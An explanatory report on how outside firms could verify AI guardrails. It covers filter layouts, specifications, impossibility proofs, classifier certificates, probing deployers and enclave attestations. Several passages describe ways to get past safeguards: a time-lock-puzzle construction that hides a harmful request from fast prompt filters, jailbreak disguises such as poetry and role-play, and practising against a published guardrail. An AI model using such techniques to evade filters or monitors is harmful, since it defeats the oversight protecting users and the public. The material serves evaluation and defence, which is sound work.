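# Can outside firms verify that a guardrail makes an AI system safe?

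## What is handed over, and what would an outside firm have to verify?

A guardrail is a separate filter or monitor around an AI model that blocks inputs, outputs or actions a policy forbids. Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but that training sometimes fails, and a guardrail gives a second chance to stop the exchange. Many guardrails are classifiers, which are AI models that take a piece of text and return a label such as "harmful" or "harmless", much as an email spam filter does. *Safeguard* is a broader term for any measure against harm from an AI system, including guardrails, refusal training, account checks and monitoring.

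Guardrails can sit in several places. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the manual for a filter that Amazon's cloud business sells, describes a simple layout. An input filter checks the user's message. If the filter flags it, the user gets a fixed refusal text instead of the model's answer. Otherwise, an output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. The output filter replaces a flagged answer with the fixed text or masks the sensitive parts.

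That layout covers conversation but not agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things like run code, query databases and send email. For agents, Microsoft offers four checkpoints in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool checkpoints are in preview. A Foundry customer builds a guardrail from controls, each of which specifies a risk, the checkpoints to scan, and an action to take. When the guardrail is for a model rather than an agent, the action can be just to annotate the text, so what Microsoft calls a "guardrail" may not block anything.

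### Who specifies, builds, runs and checks

It helps to distinguish four roles in providing a guardrail, even where one organisation fills several of them. The specifier writes the specification, which states what the guardrail must block, what it must let through and how often it may err. The implementer builds the guardrail. The deployer runs the AI system with the guardrail fitted. The outside verifier, a firm or institute that is neither the deployer nor the guardrail's maker, checks the safety claim.

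Guardrails most often change hands through a sale, in which a vendor makes a filter and a customer fits it to its own system. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 such systems from 17 developers, including both purpose-built filters and general chat models instructed to act as filters. They call these filters "the operational base of every safety claim a deployer can make", which is a little strong, since a deployer can also point to refusal training or to checks on its users.

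A sale does not determine who the specifier is. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a classifier that anyone may download, with no fixed policy. The deployer writes a policy and submits it with each piece of text. The classifier returns a verdict and its reasoning, and the deployer decides what, if anything, to do with the verdict. Five months later, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added ready-written policies on teenage users, so a deployer can now get both the policy and the classifier from OpenAI, though it can still ignore every verdict.

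In the other kind of handoff, outsiders supply knowledge or a method and an AI laboratory builds the guardrail. The best documented case concerns nuclear weapons. From April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, tested Anthropic's Claude AI models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. According to Anthropic, the agency then drew up a list of risk indicators that separate worrying conversations from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.

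The classifier was difficult to check because NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic would not hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial test cases, which FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* numbers at more than 300. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then made adjustments, and the two repeated the process. This was a good test of whether Anthropic had understood the indicators, but a weaker test of the indicators themselves, because NNSA had written them and also graded the results.

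LawZero would be a purer case because the whole method would come from outside. The Montreal nonprofit, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025, wants to build "Scientist AI", a system trained to make honest predictions and to pursue no goals of its own. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes a guardrail that uses this system to estimate the probability that another AI agent's proposed action will cause harm. If the probability crosses a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

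But the handoff has not happened yet. At the launch, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI laboratories to pay for training at the scale of the leading models, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), a LawZero vice-president said that the immediate goal was a tool to attach to existing models, and that the group hoped to work its method into the systems of companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, gives 2027 as the date for the first working products. In December 2026 LawZero still described Scientist AI as under development, and no AI company is known to be building the guardrail.

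LawZero already has a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use. It is a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, the training is extremely unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the argument rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse by people, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agents built on top of the predictor. A laboratory that adopted the method could rely on the argument only if its own training run met the same conditions, and somebody would have to check that it did.

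### Testing, evaluation, audit, certification

People use these four words loosely. Here they have separate meanings.

Testing a guardrail means running cases through it and counting its errors, which gives two rates. The detection rate is the share of forbidden cases the guardrail blocks (the rest is the miss rate), and the false-positive rate is the share of permitted cases it wrongly blocks. Anthropic's nuclear classifier had a detection rate of 94.8% on the artificial prompts and no false positives. The company's headline figure of 96% accuracy combines the two rates, so it depends on the mix of prompts. Judging from the published numbers, nearly three quarters of the test cases were harmful, whereas nuclear conversations of any kind are rare in real traffic.

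Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system's safeguards fail. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) uses the term for NNSA's work on Claude. Red teams look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, so someone who has one doesn't need to find a new one for each request.

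Evaluation means judging whether the evidence, including test results, is good enough for a stated requirement. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives developers five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. It also sees value in letting them criticise the final justification, though the developer still makes the decision.

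*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing a leading AI company as rigorously verifying its safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors are third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper also grades audits by how much confidence each supports.

Certification is a signed statement that a particular system met a particular standard, written for people who will never see the evidence. Its value depends on the institutions behind the signature. Andrew Nathaniel Forde, who heads AI research at KPMG Canada, told Patriquin that drivers crossing a bridge trust "the system behind the concrete", which includes stamped drawings, inspections and professional bodies that can end a career. Forde said AI has no equivalent yet.

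Demand for outside checking is growing. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December 2026 that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of that month. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies also have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, so auditors could start work a month before those standards exist.

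### One request, six claims

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant and worries that someone will use it to get help with chemical weapons. As a guardrail, it buys a filter from a vendor and puts it around the assistant. The specification allows the filter to miss at most 1% of forbidden requests and to block at most 0.5% of permitted ones. The company then asks an outside firm to certify that the guardrail makes the assistant safe against this misuse.

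What the company wants certified is really six claims, and evidence for one of them is seldom evidence for the next.

1. The specification captures the danger. Somebody has to write down what counts as help with chemical weapons, and a question about how a nerve agent affects the body may come from a poisoner or from a nursing student. Outside expertise matters here, as it did with NNSA, whose shareable list presumably left out whatever had to stay secret. The AI Security Institute also recommends naming the attackers a safeguard is meant to stop, since a filter that defeats a curious amateur may not defeat a trained chemist. The two percentages are no help with any of this. A filter can score perfectly against a bad list.

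2. The implementation matches the specification. This is where the 1% and the 0.5% belong. With a traditional classifier, as OpenAI explains, developers train on thousands of labelled examples and the text of the policy never enters the classifier, which picks up the boundary from the examples alone. An inspector therefore cannot lay the policy beside the code and compare them line by line. OpenAI's newer classifier does take the policy text as an input, but the company reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better. Either way, someone has to measure the match.

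3. That implementation is what runs. The firm may test one filter while users meet another, or none, and nobody need have lied. In Microsoft's Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the guardrail on the underlying model, so a customer who sets up violence checks for the agent's inputs and outputs and forgets the tool checkpoints has an agent whose tool calls go unscanned. Even the settings invite mistakes. Microsoft's documentation labels the "low" severity threshold "least restrictive", although it flags everything from low severity upwards and so blocks the most. Partial coverage can also be deliberate. When Anthropic launched its nuclear classifier, it ran on only a limited amount of Claude traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), and elsewhere Anthropic describes giving some users, after vetting them by hand,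 access to models without the usual output classifiers. A tester with an ordinary account would struggle to discover either fact.

4. It holds in ordinary use and under attack. Ordinary use is messier than a test set. After its clean score on artificial prompts, the nuclear classifier flagged real conversations that were only about news from the Middle East, and Anthropic needed a further step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, to recognise them as harmless. Attack is a different problem, because the attacker chooses the input. A 1% miss rate describes the requests in the test; someone who finds a wording that works can go on using it. Anthropic pays substantial rewards to people who report universal jailbreaks, which suggests how seriously it takes the possibility that some remain.

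5. The remaining risk of the whole system is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues warn against what they call abstraction errors, in which an assessor examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. The chemical-weapons filter might meet both its targets while the company offers the same model through a second, unfiltered service. Or the error could run the other way: the model's own refusals might catch most of what the filter misses. And even with every route mapped, whether the leftover risk is acceptable is a judgement about how much harm to tolerate. The firm can inform that judgement, but no test result will make it.

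6. All this stays true after updates. AWS periodically updates the models underneath its guardrails. The updates apply automatically, with no action on the customer's part, and AWS advises customers to keep testing. The purpose is a good one, since new attacks call for new defences, but the filter that a firm tested may not be the filter in service a month later. Brundage and colleagues think that some audit conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once a key assumption behind them no longer holds. In the example, the vendor could change the filter the week after the firm signs its certificate, and the company might not notice.

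## What must a guardrail's specification say, and can compliance be proved?

Suppose the company in the chemical-weapons example had given its vendor no percentages, only the rule "never output anything dangerous". An outside firm could not test a filter against that rule, because two chemists would disagree about which answers are dangerous and so count different errors in the same test. A single weapon recipe in the logs would prove that the filter broke the rule. But the firm could not prove compliance with "never" even from a thousand clean logs, because the next conversation may contain a recipe.

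*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that when a computer program must follow a rule of the form "never do X", an observer can confirm every violation by watching, but no method based on checkable evidence can confirm compliance for every compliant program. Rules of the form "always answer eventually" are harder to check, because a finite record generally settles neither compliance nor violation. A rule is checkable when some finite record settles it for good. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a rule that a program must publish a signed statement before it acts.

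The sentence also has a useless solution, because a filter that blocks every answer never outputs anything dangerous.

### Rewriting the rule so that someone can test it

The AI Security Institute suggests starting from the usage policy. "Users may not use the model for cyber attacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from using the model for cyber attacks", with the expected attackers and any assumptions stated alongside. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, go further. They want the rule to say what error rate it tolerates, for which distribution of use (the mix of requests that users send) and against which attacker, and to name the people who review the errors. For the chemical-weapons filter, with invented numbers beyond the original two, that might look like this:

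- **Forbidden content:** production routes and dispersal methods for the agents on an attached list. Two chemists label each test case and a third settles disagreements.
- **Ordinary use:** the filter blocks at most 0.5% of permitted requests, sampled from the assistant's last three months of traffic. It misses at most 1% of forbidden requests, which people outside the vendor write for the test.
- **Adversary:** each tester has an ordinary account, an undergraduate chemistry degree, the published jailbreak methods and 40 hours. At most one tester in 20 gets a full answer to any of ten set questions.
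- **Assumptions:** users can reach the model only through the filter, and the company closes an account after five flagged requests.
- **Errors:** a named employee reviews complaints about blocked requests and reports of missed ones, and has the authority to change the policy or switch the assistant off.

A firm can complete these tests, which produce a finite record of results, but generalizing from a sample to all future traffic is still a statistical inference.

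The specification has to say where the forbidden requests come from, because real traffic contains very few of them. It also needs a separate number for the adversary, since a low average error can hide a bad outcome. Amer and colleagues express this as a bound. If a fraction α of uses come from an attacker, the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each such output does harm of at least λ, then the expected harm per use is at least ασλ, however low the average error is. For example, if a system handles ten million conversations a year and one in a million comes from a capable attacker who succeeds half the time, attackers get five forbidden answers a year, and the average error over all conversations barely changes.

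The limit on false positives matters for safety as well as convenience. Amer and colleagues argue that withholding information can do harm. A filter that refused to tell a paramedic about nerve-agent antidotes would be a clear example, but the miss rate would not count it because that rate covers only harmful content the filter fails to block.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray 2026) explains that a filter can change the distribution of use for an agent, because the agent may try a different step after the filter blocks one. Logs from before the company installed the filter may therefore not show how often it will err once it is on. The sample should come from the system with the filter running.

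### When an exact guardrail exists

A tolerated error rate sounds like a concession to poor engineering. For some policies it is unavoidable, and Amer and colleagues identify which ones.

They treat a policy as a set of forbidden strings of text. A guard is a program that receives a prompt and the model's output, always finishes, and either blocks or passes the output. The guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both. A policy is *decidable* if some algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time, whether any given string is forbidden. They prove that if a model can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

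One direction is easy. If an algorithm decides the policy, use it as the guard.

For the other direction, we assume an exact guard exists and use it to decide whether any given string *w* is forbidden. The guard's verdict is only sure to be right for outputs that the model can actually give to the prompt, so we first need a prompt that can produce *w*. To find one, we run the model on every pair of a prompt and a setting of its random choices, one after another, until it outputs *w*. The search must end because the model can produce every string. We then give the guard that prompt and *w*, and its verdict is correct because the guard is exact. This procedure decides the policy, so if the policy is undecidable, no exact guard can exist.

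The same argument shows that a guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and again have an algorithm that decides the policy. A sound guard makes all of these mistakes by blocking permitted outputs.

Some policies are undecidable because, as Alan Turing proved, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. For example, a policy might forbid any program that would ever delete a user's files. An attacker can submit a program that runs a long calculation and deletes the files only if the calculation finishes. To classify all such programs correctly, a guard would have to determine whether each calculation finishes, which no algorithm can do. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds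 one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

Whether the theorem rules out a perfect chemical-weapons filter depends on how the company defines the forbidden set. A list of banned phrases is decidable, and a simple text search enforces it exactly, but an attacker can evade it by rewording the request. A definition by effect, such as "any text that would lead its reader to build the weapon", is closer to what the company wants. Amer and colleagues prove that such a policy is undecidable for an idealised reader who can carry out any program perfectly, with unlimited time and memory. They state that the theorem does not apply to human beings. A company could also make its policy decidable by forbidding whatever a chosen reference program flags. An exact guard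 would then be trivial to build, and the difficulty would lie in determining whether the reference program correctly identifies dangerous text.

A lesser-known result in the same paper matters more to an outside verifier. If the forbidden set is infinite, no algorithm can determine from the code of any given guard whether that guard is sound, even for decidable policies such as banned phrases. For any program, one can build a guard that passes a string if the program stops within as many steps as the string has characters, and blocks it otherwise. If the program never stops, the guard blocks everything and is sound. If it does stop, the guard passes every sufficiently long string, including forbidden ones, so it is unsound. A general test for soundness would therefore also determine which programs stop, which no algorithm can do.

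An outside firm therefore cannot guarantee a correct verdict on every vendor's source code. It can still prove properties of a particular guard, especially if the vendor builds the guard in a form that makes proof easy or supplies the proof. Some ordinary software is already checked this way. The eBPF verifier, which checks small extension programs before they run inside an operating system's core, admits only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe programs, as Pérez-Acle notes.

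### What the theorem leaves open

Real models stop at a maximum length, so their forbidden outputs form a finite set, and a table of those outputs would in principle be an exact guard. Amer and colleagues point out that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the correct table for every length limit. The table would also be too large to build, because an assistant that writes up to 1,000 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10^5000 possible answers.

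The theorem also sets no lower bound on average error. For any policy and any distribution of outputs, some finite set of strings covers, say, 99.9% of what the model will produce. A guard that passes only the permitted strings in this set is sound and wrongly blocks at most 0.1% of outputs, though someone would still have to label the set correctly. A critic therefore can't use the theorem to show that a vendor's miss rate must be higher than the 1% it reports.

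Pérez-Acle tested how much a checker's average and worst-case performance can differ. In a simulation of 2.2 million small random programs, about 1.6% eventually performed a forbidden action. Among the longest programs, a checker that ran each one for only 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. At 128 steps it missed none. Pérez-Acle then wrote programs that run the checker on themselves and do the opposite of what it predicts. Seven of the eight checkers tested failed on these programs every time, and only the slowest, which ran each program for the whole time limit, got them right. A time limit makes every such rule decidable, but Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right must take roughly as long on some programs as running them would. The percentages don't carry over to chatbots, which are not small random programs, but the difference between the two results is a good reason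 for a specification to cover ordinary use and adversarial use separately.

### Checking actions instead of text

Exact enforcement is easier when the guardrail watches what a program does. Amer and colleagues call such a guardrail a monitor. It sees each action just before it happens and can stop the program. If the policy is a list of forbidden actions, a monitor can enforce it exactly by stopping the program whenever its next action is on the list. No guard can always predict from a program's text whether it will delete files, but a monitor only needs to recognise the delete command when it comes. This works if the specification lists the harmful actions and the monitor can see and stop every action.

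Ray illustrates the boundary with an assistant that sends emails and payments. One rule caps how much the assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and blocks any transfer that would exceed the cap. Another rule forbids sending anything after the user revokes access, so the gate only has to record whether access has been revoked. The gate can enforce both rules exactly. A third rule forbids emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list. The gate can check the address exactly, but a fallible classifier has to judge whether the text contains personal information, so this rule needs an error rate.

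A gate also cannot enforce some rules about actions, such as "a confirmation eventually follows every payment". It can't take back a payment that has gone out, and blocking payments in advance would also block those that a confirmation would have followed.

Exact checks can make an agent safer without making it less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes small Python checks on an agent's tool calls and the state of its database. In the reported case, the checks improved both safety and task success, because the action they blocked would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish.

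A monitor adds little protection for the company's chat assistant, because the main danger is that the assistant gives somebody harmful instructions. To prevent that, the monitor has to classify the text before it goes out, which is the original problem again. "Never order a substance on this list" would be an exact rule, but it would apply only if the assistant could order supplies. Harm can also come from ordinary actions, such as writing a file, when the file's contents are dangerous.

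### Filters that would take too long to run

An exact filter that exists in principle may still be too slow to use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models no efficient filter can pick out the harmful prompts. They assume the filter runs much faster than the model, which is usually why a company would use one.

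The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic puzzle that is quick to create but slow to solve. In the standard version, the solver must compute *r* raised to the power 2^*t*, modulo a large number *n*. The solver's only known method is to square *r* *t* times in a row, and extra computers do not help. The creator knows the two primes whose product is *n* and can use them to take a shortcut.

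An attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. The attacker uses these bits in place of the random choices a text generator makes when it writes innocent prompts, so the output reads like an ordinary prompt. The model in the proof recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that runs for much less time than the model cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell this prompt from a harmless one, though it could if it had as much time as the model.

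Nobody has found a commercial model that decodes prompts like this, and Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography tend to turn up later in real attacks, and cite the theft of over $60 million through an Ethereum flaw in 2016. The warning is fair, but the theorem shows only that some models defeat every fast prompt filter, not that the company's model is one of them.

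In that construction, the model's answer to the hidden request may be readable, so a filter on the answers might catch it. Ball and colleagues have a second theorem about output filters, but it applies only when the harm is hard to recognise. They hide in the output a puzzle that no efficient program can solve, and define the output as harmful if the puzzle's solution is harmful. This could be a reasonable model of a complicated business plan whose damage appears only after somebody carries it out, but it is a poor model of a weapon recipe, because an attacker can't use a recipe that no reader can extract. For the chemical-weapons filter, the two theorems are a reason to check the assistant's answers as well as the user's requests.

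Ball and colleagues also apply their results to Scientist AI, the predictor that LawZero wants to use as a guardrail. They argue that if the predictor is less capable than the agent it monitors, it cannot reliably catch every harmful prompt. If it is equally capable, they see little reason to use the untrusted agent at all. The theorems support the first claim only for agents like the constructed model. The second claim is weaker, since a company might want a predictor to judge harm and still need an agent to do the work.

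### The NIST proof

The best-known impossibility claim comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which drew a stronger conclusion than its proof supports. In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. It concluded that some prompt will always get through and that it is only a matter of finding it.

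*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The argument concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a forbidden prompt and *n* is a fixed large number. The statement is true for infinitely many prompts, because there are infinitely many forbidden prompts and only finitely many short programs. Suppose a program searches through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until a checker accepts a proof of the statement for some *x*, and then outputs that *x*. This program needs only about log₂ *n* bits plus a constant, which is much less than *n*. If it ever output a prompt, the statement the checker had just accepted would be false. So the checker can never accept a proof of any such statement, even though many are true.

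This does limit what a checker can prove, but the unprovable fact is about the length of the programs that print a prompt. A guardrail only has to determine whether the prompt is forbidden. The search program in the proof goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, so the proof assumes that a program can recognise them. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the phrase "nerve agent". Vassilev's theorem applies to this policy, yet a text search blocks every forbidden prompt and no others. An attacker could ask about the same chemicals in different words, but that would be a fault in the specification, since the filter would still have done what it required.

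Vassilev also extends the theorem to real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The gap is wider here because the forbidden prompts form a finite set, and an exact filter exists for any finite set, though it may be impractical.

NIST advises developers to keep red-teaming, update the guardrails as new attacks appear, and prepare to limit the damage when one succeeds. This is good advice even without the theorem. Vassilev supports it better elsewhere in the paper by listing ways to disguise a request, including poetry, role-play, text drawn in symbols, and slow escalation over many messages. An auditor who wants to cite a mathematical limit should use the decidability theorem and state its conditions.

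### Certificates for a particular classifier

None of these results rules out a proof about one particular guardrail. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such proofs for three toxic-text classifiers, which they trained themselves from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

In a classifier of this type, a large network first turns the text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. A small final layer, the classification head, then turns the point into a score between 0 and 1. It multiplies each coordinate *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ, adds the products and a constant *b* to get a total *z*, and computes the score as σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). If the score is above a threshold, the classifier flags the text.

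Kezins and colleagues defined harm by running 10,000 known harmful samples through each classifier and drawing a box around the resulting points. Every point in the box counts as harmful, even if it matches none of the samples. They wanted a certificate proving that the classifier's head flags every point in the box.

Nobody has to check every point. A higher *z* always gives a higher score, so it is enough to find the lowest *z* in the box. Each coordinate contributes separately. If the box runs from *l*ᵢ to *u*ᵢ in a given dimension, the worst case is the low end when the weight is positive and the high end when it is negative:

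*z*_min = Σ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*

If σ(*z*_min) is above the threshold, the head flags every point in the box. For example, a two-dimensional head might have weights 2 and −1, no constant and a threshold of 0.5. If the first coordinate runs from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1, *z*_min is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. The score is σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so the box passes. If one stray sample extends the first coordinate's range down to 0, *z*_min falls to −1 and the score to about 0.27, so the box fails.

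All three classifiers failed. They failed with one large box and with several smaller boxes around clusters of samples, and they failed again at a lower, more cautious threshold. (For Llama the two thresholds were the same.)

The single large box was certain to fail because some of the harmful samples inside it already scored far below the thresholds. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, against normal thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. Kezins and colleagues correctly cite these misses as evidence that the failures are real, but anyone could have found the misses by running the classifier on the samples, without using geometry.

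The team's other method gives a percentage instead of a pass or fail. It fits a distribution made of one or more bell curves to the harmful points and calculates how much of it the head would score above the threshold. At the normal threshold, the coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. At the cautious threshold, it was 98%, 80% and 100%, respectively.

These percentages describe the fitted clouds, not the share of real harmful texts detected. BERT's was 100%, but at least one real harmful sample scored 0.070, below even the cautious threshold of 0.13. At that threshold, the published accuracy figures imply that BERT wrongly flagged 59 of the 100 harmless texts in a test set, while the company's specification would allow 0.5%. Higher coverage also didn't mean better measured performance. Llama was by far the best of the three models at separating harmful from harmless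 test texts and GPT-2 was the worst, yet GPT-2 had higher coverage than Llama at both thresholds. This may be partly because the team had to fit a cruder kind of cloud to Llama's points.

The method has more basic limits. It verifies only the head, not the large network that places each text in the space. An attacker who rewords a request is trying to make the network place it outside the box, where the certificate gives no protection. Even without an attacker, the boxes miss many harmful texts. When the team built Llama's box from 9,900 samples and tested it on 100 new harmful ones, only 23% fell inside.

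The samples also limit what the certificate can cover. Kezins and colleagues used toxic text, so even a perfect result would have no bearing on chemical weapons. And when a box fails, nobody can turn the failing point back into words. A vendor would learn that a weak spot exists but would have no prompt to fix, and some weak spots may match no possible text. The method does at least need little computation, about four hours of graphics-processor time for the whole study. It could be a useful extra check for a firm with access to a classifier's internals, but nobody has yet shown that it works on a commercial guardrail.

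A statistical certificate avoids the geometry. Ray uses conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from the scores of labelled violations so that a new violation from the same source has at most a chosen probability of being allowed. The guarantee holds for finite samples and needs no theory of how the classifier works. But with a 1% limit and fewer than 99 labelled violations, the standard method can meet the limit only by blocking everything. The guarantee also depends on new violations resembling the old ones, and an attacker who rewrites requests to lower their scores breaks that condition.

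## How can an outsider tell that the specified guardrail is the one running?

After a firm has tested a guardrail, the deployer might skip it to save money, leave it off one route by mistake, loosen the threshold after complaints about blocked requests, or swap in a cheaper version months later. Users would struggle to notice, because a filter doesn't change the replies it lets through. Even a refusal is only weak evidence that the filter is running, since the model's own training may have produced it.

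Some sellers do cheat. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known AI models. The services failed 45.83% of the tests that checked which model was answering, and their safety behaviour was unpredictable. A company with a reputation to lose has less reason to cheat, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary deployers.

### Probing from outside

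The cheapest check is for a firm to open an ordinary account, send requests and study the replies, which requires nobody's permission. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how well this works when a provider advertises one model and secretly serves a cheaper one.

The tests often failed to detect a substituted model. Classifiers trained in earlier research could tell different models apart by their writing about 98% of the time, but such classifiers did no better than guessing when the substitute was a compressed copy of the advertised model. A statistical comparison of many replies also did no better than chance when the provider swapped the model on only 20% of requests. Asking the model its name often fails too, because the provider can add a hidden instruction to give a different one. A provider that recognises standard test questions can send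 only those to the real model.

The best software test compares log probabilities, which measure how likely each word fragment was according to the model. But the tester needs its own copy of the advertised model, and the provider has to reveal the log probabilities. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test reliably catches a provider determined to cheat. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate what share of requests a reseller diverts to another model, but like the other tests, it checks for swapped models rather than missing filters.

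A missing filter should be easier to detect than a compressed model. While testing the system, the firm can collect requests that the model answers with the filter off and that the filter blocks when it is on. If the deployer later skips the filter on 20% of requests, sending 20 of these probes gives the firm about a 99% chance of catching it. If the deployer skips only 1%, the firm needs about 300 probes for a 95% chance. A harmless sentence that the filter wrongly blocks is also good for identifying it, since a different filter would probably let the sentence through.

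These numbers hold only if the deployer treats the probes like other traffic. A deployer that recognises the firm's account could run the filter only for that account. The firm can make this harder by using fresh prompts and unremarkable accounts, but probing is still better at detecting carelessness than fraud.

### Reading the settings and the logs

A firm with the deployer's cooperation can check directly which filter covers which service, where the thresholds are, whether a flag blocks the text or only annotates it, and which customers are exempt. This takes mostly staff time and would catch a mistake like the forgotten tool checkpoints in Microsoft's Foundry.

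The deployer's logs help to show whether the settings had any effect, but bills from other companies are better evidence because the deployer doesn't control them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to oversee AI systems in use, found that the large providers already meter every request for billing. If one company supplies the model and another the filter, the outside firm could compare their bills. Ten million requests to the model and nine million to the filter would suggest that a million bypassed the filter. Matching totals would prove less, because the deployer could pay for the checks and ignore the results.

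Records also have gaps. According to Ansari, Google's customers have to switch on the logs that record access to data. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers get approval to have none kept. An outside firm that arrives in the third month may find no logs unless the deployer kept its own copies.

An outside firm can read only what its contract lets it see. It has to trust that the settings the deployer shows it are the ones running for users, and that nobody changes them after it leaves.

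### How Proof-of-Guardrail works

Special hardware can replace some of that trust. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a computer designed to prevent even the machine's operator from reading or altering what runs inside. It can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program ran and what it produced. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use attestations to let a deployer prove that a public guardrail checked a reply, while keeping the rest of its agent secret.

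1. The deployer puts the guardrail inside a wrapper program, *f*, which handles everything that goes into or out of the agent. The source code of *f* is public.
2. The enclave loads *f* and records a measurement, *m*. This is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the program. Changing even one character of the program changes the hash.
3. The deployer then loads its private agent as a secret input. The measurement does not cover the agent, so nobody outside has to see it.
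4. A user sends a request, *x*. The agent works on it under the guardrail's supervision, and *f* returns a response, *r*.
5. The program computes a second hash, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), which commits it to that exact request and response. The platform signs a document containing *m* and *d* with a key that the deployer does not hold.
6. The user checks that the signature is genuine, that *m* matches the hash of the public source code once built, and that *d* matches the request sent and the reply received.

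A deployer that weakens the guardrail's code gets the wrong *m*, and one that edits the reply afterwards gets the wrong *d*.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on AWS's Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the reply in another 100. The user's check caught every change. The trials tested whether the software worked as designed and did not include an attack on the enclave.

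The enclave increased waiting time by 34% on average, and by 25% to 38% for individual steps. With a content filter, checking and answering took about 3.4 seconds instead of 2.5. Producing the attestation added another 0.1 seconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server at $0.0104, mainly because the enclave must keep all its software in memory. But the difference is only about $130 a month, a small expense for a company.

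### What the proof leaves out

The content filter in the experiment, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe cases, and 41% of the cases it flagged were safe. An unsafe reply it missed would still come with a valid proof. Jin and colleagues therefore warn that nobody should advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. Publishing the guardrail also helps a dishonest deployer, who can practise on a copy until harmful replies get through. In the paper's example, a financial news agent gives false advice along with a valid proof.

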